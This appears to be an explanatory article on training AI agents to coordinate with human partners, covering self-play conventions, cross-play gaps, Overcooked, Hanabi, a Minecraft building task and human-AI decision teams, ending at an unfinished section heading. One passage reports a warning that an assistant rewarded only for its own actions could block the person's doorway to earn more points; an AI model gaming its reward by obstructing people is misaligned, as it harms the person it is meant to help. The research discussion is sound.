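# Training AI agents to coordinate with people: the limits of predefined rewards and labelled data, and the use of human models

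## What coordination with a person asks of an agent

Human–AI coordination is the study of how people and machines can work on one task at the same time. The machine is an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include a self-driving car merging into traffic, a robot on an assembly line, and a chatbot helping someone write a contract. Engineers usually train agents either to score well under a rule they wrote beforehand or to reproduce recorded examples. The first method has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. Training an agent to work with a person is harder because the value of its action depends on what the person does next, and nobody has a written rule for how the person decides.

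### Two cooks, one kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with an example in which a person and an agent share a small kitchen and have to serve as many onion soups as they can. One pot holds a finished soup, and a second still needs onions. Because of the counter layout, the person is better placed to fill pots and the agent to deliver soup, so the efficient plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the agent plates the soup. But the person is standing near the plates and is clearly about to take one. An agent that assumes its partner is efficient will head for a plate anyway, and the second pot will stay unfilled.

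The *state* is everything that matters about the kitchen at one moment: where each cook stands, what each one holds, and what is in the pots. An *action* is a single choice, such as a step to the left. A *policy* is the rule a cook, whether a person or an AI agent, uses to choose actions based on what they have observed. It may give probabilities instead of one fixed choice. The *reward* is a number the task gives at each step, such as 20 points when a soup reaches the serving counter and nothing otherwise. The *return* is the total reward over a whole game, so eight soups make a return of 160. Many researchers also discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that a soup now counts for slightly more than a soup later.

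Reinforcement learning trains a policy to achieve the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent plays many games, badly at first, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Someone has to write the scoring rule, or *predefined reward*, before training starts. This rule scores outcomes, and the agent's human partner cannot change it. Designers often add to it for convenience. For example, Carroll and colleagues sped up early training by giving their agents small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot or picking up a plate while soup was cooking, then reduced those rewards to zero as training went on.

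Supervised learning needs no score, only *labelled data*, which means recorded inputs, each paired with the output that the trained system should match. For a cook, the input might be a state and the label the action that a human player took in it. The algorithm adjusts the policy to give the recorded action more probability. The usual penalty for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the policy gave to that action. Supervised learning of a policy from recorded human actions is called *behaviour cloning*. Labels can also be correct answers to questions, or people's judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. In each case training improves the match to the recorded labels, so serving soup counts only to the extent that the recorded cooks did it.

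### One score, two policies

The kitchen is a *common-payoff game*, meaning all players receive the same reward. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Carroll and colleagues show why the difference matters with a pair of two-move games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the human opponent blunders. In the common-payoff game, it picks the branch that gives both players 8 if the partner plays well, but the partner blunders and both get 1, the lowest possible score. An agent that expects good play therefore benefits from an opponent's mistakes but can do badly because of a partner's.

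The quantity to maximise is the expected joint return. With the person's policy written π<sub>H</sub> and the agent's π<sub>A</sub>, it is

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\,\big],\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{A})$$

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward that both cooks receive at step *t*, which the scoring rule *R* computes from the state *s*<sub>t</sub> and the cooks' actions (the *a* terms). *T* is the length of the game, and 𝔼 is the average over chance, including any randomness in the policies. *J* takes two policies, so the agent's policy can be scored only with a given partner. A *best response* is the π<sub>A</sub> that maximizes *J* for a particular π<sub>H</sub>. The best response to a cook who always goes for plates is a poor response to one who always goes for onions.

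A designer who lacks π<sub>H</sub> needs a substitute for it. The most common choice is *self-play*, in which the agent trains with copies of itself and the algorithm improves both partners together. Copies can settle on any arrangement that works. If the kitchen has a counter in the middle, two cooks can avoid collisions by both walking clockwise round it or both walking anticlockwise. Such a choice is a *convention*, like driving on the left. It is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it.

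*Cross-play* is the score that agents from different training runs get when they play together, written *J*(π₁⁽¹⁾, π₂⁽²⁾), with the run in brackets. It reveals conventions specific to one run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid one another. In each self-play run, the robots settle at random on left or right, so partners from the same run never crash, but partners from different runs crash half the time.

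In its wider sense, *zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner never met in training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* for a narrower case, in which several designers agree on a learning method, train their agents separately, and bring them together once. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) keeps the term for that case and uses "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may come from anywhere, including when the partner is a person. This distinction matters when reading results, because a high score in cross-play, which pairs agents from independent training runs, shows that agents trained by the same method coordinate with each other, but not that they can coordinate with a person. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still describes such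 pairing as the usual evaluation for zero-shot coordination.

Hu and colleagues also note that if a designer could accurately predict what a person will do in every situation, the agent would only need to learn a best response to those predictions.

### What "human model" can mean

A *human model*, broadly, is any model that predicts what a person will do. Researchers use this term, and the related term "mental model", for at least three different things, so a claim that a system "models the human" is hard to judge without knowing which one is meant.

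The simplest model of a person predicts actions. It takes in the state, perhaps with some history, and gives a probability for each thing the person might do next. The cook that Carroll and colleagues trained by behaviour cloning on recorded games is an example. It can predict that a player will reach for a plate without representing any reason for it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, which uses a language model to write small programs that reproduce someone's observed behaviour. Despite its title, the paper states explicitly that it covers only action prediction. It defends this on philosophical grounds, arguing that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then predicting a person's internal decision states amounts to inferring their beliefs.

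A second kind of human model estimates the person's goals and beliefs. A *mental model* is what a person believes about the task, the partner and the effects of actions, and an agent can learn an estimate of it. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls this estimate a "mental world model" and includes beliefs, goals and intentions in it. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), compares the first two kinds of human model in a simulated driving task. Its "black box" model is a neural network that predicts the human driver's plan directly from the recent past and the robot's plan. The alternative assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as distance from other cars and forward progress, and learns the weights from recorded driving. Both predict a manoeuvre, but only the alternative estimates what the driver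 wants. It does not model mistaken beliefs the driver may have about the road.

Suppose the person in the kitchen is about to take a plate because she wrongly believes the second pot is full. An agent that predicts actions well will foresee that she takes the plate. If it also estimates her belief, it has reason to expect that she would change course if someone drew her attention to the pot.

The person also has a view of the agent. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, give this view a separate symbol from the agent's model of the person, which makes sense because it is in the person's head and no training algorithm can change it directly. The agent can influence it by acting in ways the person can easily interpret or by explaining itself. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier findings that teams tend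 to do better when people see the AI's abilities accurately. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbot users. After an error, an effective user guesses what information the system lacked and revises their view of it. This view is part of the person's mental model, so an agent could in principle estimate it as well.

Many systems that their makers describe as modelling humans only predict people's actions. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) found significantly less research on how an AI can form a mental model of people than on how people form a mental model of the AI.

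An agent that predicts a person's actions well may still misjudge what the person is thinking. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately. They had 25 pairs of people do a map task, in which a guide describes a route and a follower draws it, and then asked the participants what they had been thinking at each of 2,987 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the follower's next type of action 56 to 59% of the time and the follower's view of the team goal 68 to 72% of the time. For guides, it was right about the type of action every time but about the view of the goal only 35 to 41% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that success at one need not imply success at the other. However, the perfect score for guides is an artefact, because guides could only send messages, and the model was poor at predicting the content of those messages.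 A better argument for the conclusion is that the same action, such as reaching for a plate in a kitchen, can fit several different beliefs.

### The test tasks

Three games supply much of the evidence on training agents for human partners.

**Overcooked** is a video game about cooks, and Carroll and colleagues built a stripped-down version for two players. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. There are six actions: four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. A test game lasts 400 timesteps. The five original layouts cause different kinds of trouble:

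- *Cramped Room* is so small that the players easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each player a different job to be good at, as in the scene with the plate.
- *Coordination Ring* makes both players travel round a loop.
- *Forced Coordination* separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across the counter over carrying them round it.

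*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the cooperative card game **Hanabi** as a benchmark. Players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and identifies all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three scores zero, although much of the earlier research counted the cards played up to that point.

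In two-player Hanabi, which many of the experiments use, each player holds five cards. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of every card they need to play, so good teams use hints to convey extra meaning. If a partner points out a single red card, a sensible player will suspect that it is playable, because the partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Agents in self-play invent codes. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

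In the **Minecraft building task** from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each of which holds one of ten block types (air counts as one). Either player can move, place a block or break a block, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns the pair +1 and an incorrect one −1. Only the person sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, but real houses are regular enough that the assistant can infer much of the plan from an outline on the ground.

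### Not knowing the partner, not knowing the goal

These tasks differ in what the agent doesn't know. In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players share the same scoring rule and the agent trains on it directly, so it knows the goal but not π<sub>H</sub>, how its partner will act. In Hanabi it also cannot see its own cards, which makes the partner's habits matter more because the meaning of a hint depends on who gives it.

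In the Minecraft task, the agent does not know the goal either. The reward becomes *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>A</sup>; θ), where θ is the plan of the house. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far. Researchers call this an assistance game. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a robot and a person see a construction from different sides and the robot has to infer the person's private target. For each candidate target, a language model generates actions that the person might plausibly take, and the system compares them with what the person has done to update the robot's probabilities. An agent that infers goals this way therefore also needs to predict what the person would do given each possible goal.

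A designer can also mistake an unknown goal for a known one. Giving the cook 20 points per soup specifies the right goal only as long as the person wants soup. If she would rather have a clean counter before the guests arrive, the agent will keep fetching onions and earning points for soup she doesn't want.

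## Checking whether a predefined reward is enough

An agent trained on a predefined reward can be a bad partner even when the reward is exactly right. Even if the person does want soup, the two cooks get the same reward whether they both circle the counter clockwise or both counterclockwise. The reward therefore doesn't determine the direction, and the agent may learn the one that the person doesn't use.

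### A worked example

Reduce the kitchen to one choice. Each cook walks clockwise or anticlockwise. If the directions match, both earn 10 points, and if they differ, the cooks collide and earn nothing. When the person walks clockwise with probability *p* and the agent with probability *q*, the expected score is

$$J = 10\,[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,]$$

In self-play the partner is a copy, so *p* equals *q* and the score becomes 10[*q*² + (1−*q*)²]. This is 5 when *q* is one half and rises to 10 as *q* approaches 0 or 1. An untrained agent will almost never start at exactly one half. If it starts at 0.51, its copy walks clockwise slightly more often than not, so walking clockwise earns a slightly higher reward, and training increases *q* until both always walk clockwise. If it starts at 0.49, the same process ends with both always walking anticlockwise. Every run therefore finishes with a self-play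 score of 10. When agents from two separate runs are paired, they score 10 if their directions match and 0 if they don't, which averages 5 if each run is equally likely to end in either direction.

If the agent is paired with a person who walks clockwise 80% of the time, *p* = 0.8 and the formula gives 2 + 6*q*. The agent that learned clockwise then scores 8 and the agent that learned anticlockwise scores 2, although both had the same reward, algorithm and perfect score in training.

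If the person chooses a direction independently each time, no agent can average more than 8. If instead 80% of people always go one way and the rest always go the other, an agent that watched its partner for a lap and then followed could get close to 10. Self-play does little to train this behaviour, because the agent's copy always goes the same way.

The agent with the best self-play score can be the worse partner for others. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with three options. Two players get 2 points if they both pick the first option or both pick the second, and −2 if one picks the first and the other the second. If either picks the third, they get 1. Self-play trains agents to settle on one of the first two options, which earns 2 points with a matching partner. But if each agent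 in a population settles on one of these at random, pairs of agents average 0. An agent that always picks the third option scores 1 with anyone. An agent that knows its partner's habits can do better. If the partner picks the first option 80% of the time and the second otherwise, picking the first earns 1.2 points on average. With this kind of partner, the first option is better than the third whenever the partner picks the first more than 75% of the time.

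More training does not fix this. When all players share one reward, learners that each improve their own policy by small steps converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing alone, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). But both directions round the counter are Nash equilibria, since a cook who turns round alone will collide with the other. Convergence therefore does not ensure that the cooks learn the right direction.

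### Why the same method wins at chess

In the two small games from Carroll and colleagues, an opponent's mistake raised the agent's payoff from 3 to 7, and a partner's mistake cut it from 8 to 1. The 3 and the 8 were the agent's payoffs when the other player made its best reply, so any other reply would give the agent at least 3 against the opponent and at most 8 with the partner.

In every two-player zero-sum game, a *minimax* policy guarantees a minimum average result by doing as well as possible against its worst-case opponent. Sound self-play algorithms converge to such policies, and in a balanced game a minimax player does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) sets out this guarantee and explains that it fails once a game involves cooperation, even with infinite computing power and memory. In the paper's example, players of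 a cooperative game can send each other free-form messages, and agents that learned the game from scratch by self-play would almost certainly not end up writing English.

Conventions cause no trouble in the zero-sum case either. If one training run finds a policy that guarantees the first player at least some value *v*, and another run finds a policy that holds the first player to at most *v*, then the first player gets exactly *v* when these policies play each other, even though they were trained separately.

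If the worst-case approach were applied to cooperation, the agent in the counter example would choose a direction by coin toss. This would guarantee an average of 5 with any partner, but give up the 8 available with this one.

### How large the gap is in practice

The usual measure is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. The table gives both for agents trained by standard self-play.

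| Task | Same run | Different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 |
| Overcooked V2, Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 |
| Yōkai, two players, nine cards | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Hanabi, two players | 24.5 | 15.6 |

The Overcooked V2 figures come from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), and later work reprints them as a baseline. This version of the kitchen limits how far each cook can see and adds more ingredients and changing recipes. In both layouts in the table, one cook knows the recipe and the other needs to learn it. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that displays it, but pressing the button loses points. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A partner from another training run does not understand the signal and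 may stall or keep delivering the wrong soup. Demo Cook Simple has no button, so the informed cook has to show the recipe through the ingredients that go into the pot.

Yōkai is a card game in which players sort face-down cards into groups by colour. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a test for agents. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. Unused hint cards are worth the most points, so a pair does best by ending the game early, but it loses if the cards aren't yet sorted. Each player therefore has to judge from the other's moves what the other knows. Partners from the same training run ended early in 89% of games and won 92% of those, while partners from different runs ended early in only 35% and won half of those. Human pairs averaged 5.7 points in a small trial of 25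 games among five people. They had to remember the cards, whereas the agents had a perfect record of what they had seen.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) also paired the same self-play Hanabi agents with partners that resemble people. The average score fell to 13.6 with bots trained on human games, and to 4.0 with a bot that follows conventions human players have written down. Both kinds of bot are competent, scoring 23.8 and 21.1 respectively with their own copies. Chirra and colleagues give a team zero when it loses all its lives, so these averages can mix decent games with total failures.

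More players make the problem worse. With a similar algorithm, Forkel and colleagues found that Hanabi scores fell from 24.8 to 3.6 with three players and from 24.6 to 0.3 with four.

Forkel and colleagues also almost closed the two-player gap between self-play and cross-play without changing the game's reward. Many algorithms add a small bonus during training for keeping the policy's choices random, and they raised the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. The cross-play score rose from 15.5 to 24.5, while the self-play score barely changed. So whether separate runs would agree depended on the training procedure. But when Chirra and colleagues tested agents trained this way, the agents scored 11.6 with the bots trained on human games, slightly worse than ordinary self-play agents, and 4.4 with the bot that follows written conventions.

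A better optimiser can widen the gap. In 2026, Chirra and colleagues asked coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs, to write policies for Overcooked V2 and Yōkai. When told to maximise the self-play score, the more capable models reached higher self-play scores and showed a larger gap. The agents closed much of the gap when they were asked instead for policies that would work with unfamiliar partners.

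Clashing conventions explain only part of a gap. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, and the number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob can therefore guess the animal without any agreement with Alice. Yet agents trained in self-play fail with new partners, because each Bob has only learned about the bulbs lit by the Alice he trained with.

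To separate the effect of unfamiliar situations from that of incompatible conventions, Gessler and colleagues started training games from a wide range of situations, including ones that arise when separately trained agents play together. The agents still trained only with their own copies. In Demo Cook Simple this raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, so more than half of the gap in that layout came from unfamiliar situations. In Grounded Coordination Simple the score rose only from −55 to −17, which makes that layout better evidence that the agents had learned incompatible conventions. Designers can make agents familiar with more situations by varying the starting positions, but this cannot teach them which signals a partner uses.

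Runs of the same code may also be too alike to stand in for agents that different teams built. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in Yōkai with Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. They varied details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers. Across the 11 versions that learned to play competently, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from their own version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports testing with runs of the same code, which takes less work, though the evidence covers only one method in one game. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, as the tens and zeros do in the counter example, so the average of a handful of runs can be misleading.

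### Adding rewards for teamwork

Adding a reward for good teamwork to the reward for soup usually doesn't break the tie between the two conventions. For example, a 2-point bonus for not colliding raises the value of both from 10 to 12.

Adding the partner's reward to the agent's does not help either, because the cooks already share one reward. The sum only doubles it, to 20 for a match and 0 for a collision. Adding the partner's reward can help in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows that if each player in this game receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

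Designers also add terms to speed up learning, and there is a standard form that is safe in the sense that it leaves the equilibria alone. Let Ψ(*s*) be a number that measures how promising a state is, such as the number of onions in the pots. At each step the agent receives an extra γΨ(*s*′) − Ψ(*s*), where *s*′ is the next state. Over a whole game, these extras cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big[\gamma\Psi(s_{t+1})-\Psi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Psi(s_{T+1})-\Psi(s_1)$$

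If Ψ is zero once the game is over, only −Ψ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) remains, and it is the same for every pair of policies. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that terms of this form preserve all the Nash equilibria, and that any term of another form can change the equilibria of at least one game. Both directions round the counter therefore remain equilibria. The extra terms can still influence which equilibrium training reaches, and *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that fixed terms may lead it to a less desirable one.

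The added term must specify the person's convention to favour it, so the designer must already know what that convention is. Even then, a modest bonus may not be enough. Suppose the designer knows that the person usually walks clockwise and adds one extra point when both cooks do so. If the agent's copy walks clockwise with probability *q*, the agent earns 11*q* on average for walking clockwise and 10(1−*q*) for walking anticlockwise. Training now pushes it towards clockwise when *q* is above 10/21, or about 0.48, compared with 0.5 before the bonus. An agent that starts at 0.45 will still learn to walk anticlockwise. Giving the agent more than 10 points for walking clockwise, whatever its partner does, would prevent this, but the agent would then also walk clockwise into a person who was plainly coming the other way.

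An added term can work very well when someone has written the conventions down. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a guide to the conventions that some Hanabi players use and had them turn it into a program. They then trained a neural network by self-play with an extra term that favoured the program's choice of action. Playing with the bot that follows those conventions, the network scored about 22, compared with 4.4 for the same training method without the term. With bots trained on human games, it scored 21 to 22, compared with 11.6. This is strong evidence that the training had lacked knowledge of the conventions. The method depends on having a written guide, though, and few people have written down their conventions for everyday tasks such as sharing a kitchen.

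A badly chosen term can also reward getting in the person's way. In the Minecraft building task, Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with a standard algorithm on the shared reward, and it built almost nothing. The assistant didn't know the plan of the house, and they suspected that the person's actions were also adding too much noise to the reward. So they tried rewarding it only for its own actions. The share of the house it built rose from 2.2% to 3.5%, but the simulated person still needed about 200 actions.

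Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can act instead. Suppose 100 blocks remain. If the assistant and the person place 50 each, the house is finished, the shared reward is 100 and the assistant's own reward is 50. If the assistant obstructs the doorway and places 80 blocks alone before time runs out, the shared reward drops to 80, but the assistant's own reward rises to 80.

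### When a fixed reward may do

Many tasks don't have this problem, and either of two changes would largely remove it from the counter example. In the first, walking anticlockwise together earns only 2 points because the plates are on the wrong side. The tipping point then falls to one sixth, so self-play finds the clockwise convention from most starting points, and a sensible person would probably find it too. In the second, a collision loses so few points that mismatched cooks still earn 9. With the person who walks clockwise 80% of the time, the agent with the right habit then scores 9.8 and the other 9.2, and few designers would pay for human data to recover the difference.

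A designer can check for the first case by training several agents separately on the same reward and pairing them. Gessler and colleagues did this in the original Overcooked with ten agents per layout. In Cramped Room, partners from the same run scored 259 and partners from different runs scored 257. In Asymmetric Advantages, both scored 278. They attribute the similar scores to there being few ways to score highly in those layouts. In Coordination Ring, where two strategies are equally good, partners from the same run scored 214 and partners from different runs scored 96.

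For the second case, the designer can keep the agent fixed and swap in very different partners, including one that stands still. If the score hardly changes, the partner's habits matter little. The same comparison helps interpret other people's results. Teams of humans and AI agents have done well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the agents' individual skill may explain their success.

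A task that passes both tests still needs a trial with a person. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiment, self-play agents did much worse with a model of human players than with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues later played Cramped Room, the simplest layout, with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, some of them trained with a human model. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

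## Checking what labelled data can and cannot supply

A predefined reward does not specify which way a person walks round the counter, but recordings of people can show this. However, a label records only one output in one situation, and matching that output is a different aim from working well with someone. Different kinds of labels also leave out different information.

### Recorded human play

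Behaviour cloning teaches a policy what to do in the states that the recorded players reached. If the copy makes a mistake that none of them made, it enters a state unlike any in the data, and its next action is close to a guess. Suppose a cloned cook errs on 1% of steps and never gets back on track after the first error. In a 400-step game of Overcooked, the expected number of good steps is

$$0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^{400}\approx 97$$

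A cook who erred just as often but recovered at once would play 396 good steps. Both cooks match 99% of the labels in recorded states, so they get the same accuracy score, the usual measure in supervised learning. While errors are still rare, a cook who doesn't recover loses about ε*T*²/2 steps on average, for an error rate ε and a game of *T* steps, so doubling the length of the game roughly quadruples the loss.

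Laidlaw and colleagues appear to have seen this effect in the Minecraft building task. They trained a clone on 18 recorded games by five people. Working alone, the clone finished 41% of a house in ten minutes, and the human subjects finished 80%.

A recording also shows only how people behave with the partner they had. If a new agent tends to block the doorway, the data may not show whether people wait, go round or give up. In half of the Minecraft recordings the player had help from an experienced human, and in the other half they worked alone. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well clones predicted people who had help, using the −log *p* penalty (lower is better). A clone trained only on solo games scored 2.15, one trained only on assisted games 2.06, and one trained on both 1.99. So having a helper changed people's behaviour a little, and adding the solo recordings still improved the predictions.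 The problem is greater with an unusual agent, which may provoke reactions that neither set of recordings contains.

Pooling data from many players also loses the differences between them. The penalty is lowest when the policy reproduces the frequencies in the data, so if 80% of recorded laps go clockwise, a clone without memory walks clockwise with probability 0.8, even if no recorded player ever changed direction. Paired with someone who always walks clockwise, it collides on one lap in five. A network with memory can use the earlier moves in a game to infer which sort of player to imitate, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that such a network predicted people better than one without memory.

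### Demonstrations by an expert assistant

Recordings of an expert assistant provide labels for the job the agent will do, but they omit what the expert inferred about the person. Suppose the expert sees someone lay an outline on the ground and concludes that the house will be seven blocks wide. The recording contains only the action "place a stone here". An agent that copies the placement without the inference will put the stone in the wrong spot in the next house.

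An agent could in principle learn the inference from enough demonstrations, since nothing else would predict where the expert builds. With few demonstrations, it can match many labels without learning the inference. Laidlaw and colleagues note that movement usually makes up more than half of an assistant's actions in this task, so an agent can do fairly well on the labels by moving plausibly. Their imitation-trained assistant built about 3% of the house.

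Sometimes people can't easily demonstrate what an agent should do. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed robot that holds a peg in one arm and a plate with a hole in the other. The person controls the arm with the peg, so she has no easy way to show how she wants the other arm to hold the plate.

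### Correct answers

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the decision, for example by suggesting a diagnosis or estimating whether a borrower will repay. Training such a system on labels that give the correct answer raises its own accuracy, but the accuracy of the person and the system together also depends on which of them answers each case.

If one system is right on 90 of 100 cases and the person using it cannot spot its errors and accepts every answer, the team gets 90 right. Another system would get only 85 right on its own, but it answers only the 70 cases on which it is always right and passes the other 30 to the person, who gets 27 right. That team gets 97 right. The second system would have got only 15 of those 30 cases right, so the person answers every case it would have got wrong.

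The person's knowledge of the system can reverse the result. Suppose the 90% system makes all its mistakes within 20 cases of a recognisable type. If the person learns to take over those 20 and gets 18 right, the team gets 98 of the 100 cases right. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, focuses on the part of the person's mental model that covers when the AI errs, which a file of correct answers does not record.

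The example also leaves out the person's time. If the team gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each mistake, and loses half a point for each case the person works through, the 90% system scores 90 − 10 = 80 points and the 85% system scores 97 − 3 − 15 = 79. The more accurate system scores higher whenever the deduction for each case the person works through is more than about 0.47 points.

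These are the payoffs that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They assume that the person sees how confident the system is, trusts that figure, and either accepts the answer or solves the case herself. If she is right with probability *a*, a mistake costs *m* and solving a case costs *c*, she does best to accept when

$$\text{confidence}\;\ge\; a-\frac{c}{1+m}$$

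With the payoffs above and a person who is never wrong, the threshold is 0.75. The person ignores the system's answer below this threshold, so a system could give up accuracy on cases it finds hard in exchange for more correct answers above it.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to do this. On an artificial dataset suited to the idea, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. They also tested two types of classifier on each of four real datasets, covering lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's actual payoff fell in all eight tests. On the credit-risk data, the new linear classifier had low confidence in all its predictions and left every decision to the person, which gave a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.575 for the ordinary classifier.

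Part of the problem was the training target, which gave credit for the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer. This score rose in six of the eight cases, but the actual payoff depends only on whether the final decision is right and who made it. When Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through simple classifiers for the best actual payoff, they found improvements on four of six datasets, the largest being 0.068. So the most accurate classifier is not always the best teammate, but on real data their training method did not produce a better one. The experiments used a formula in place of a person, and Bansal and colleagues call for studies with real people.

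### Evidence the person already has

Correct answers also don't show what the person would have known without help. Suppose a doctor has five equally strong pieces of evidence, three for a benign tumour and two for a malignant one. On her own, she would decide that the tumour is benign. Her AI has only the two pieces that point to malignancy, and it reports "malignant". If she treats the report as new evidence, she counts those two pieces twice and decides, by four to three, that the tumour is malignant.

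Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this does harm. Let *o* be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and *w* the weight she gives the AI, where 1 means no discount. If she ignores the overlap completely, the AI can make her less accurate only when *o* is greater than 1 − *w*/2. It then does so if its evidence is weaker than hers by enough:

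$$\frac{\text{strength of the AI's evidence}}{\text{strength of the person's evidence}}\;<\;\frac{w+2o-2}{w}$$

If a person gives the AI full weight and the overlap is 90%, the limit is 0.8, so an AI with three quarters as much evidence as she has makes her judgment worse. If she gives it half weight, the limit drops to 0.6 and the same AI helps. Some distrust can therefore protect a person who double-counts evidence.

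Double-counting can also do harm when the AI agrees with the person. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as proof that her wrong diagnosis is right. The interface could then show how unsure the AI is and prompt her to look for other information.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on an earlier experiment where 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The harmful case hardly arose. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with help in the 2,199 usable answers. The researchers estimated an overlap of only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out that people completely neglected the overlap. People gave the AI 28.5% of the ideal weight, and at that weight even complete neglect does no harm until the overlap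 passes 86%.

The main problem was that people trusted GPT-4o too little. People working with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. When they disagreed with it, people followed its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time raised the team's score to 87.7%. The same kind of rule lowered the score with Llama by 1.4 points, probably because people had been able to read Llama's reasoning and reject some of its bad answers.

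Less overlap makes a team more accurate even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same, at least when the person ignores the overlap. Kong and colleagues recommend training the AI to supply what people miss. A designer can't do that with only the correct answers, because those answers don't show which cases people get wrong.

### Preferences between single replies

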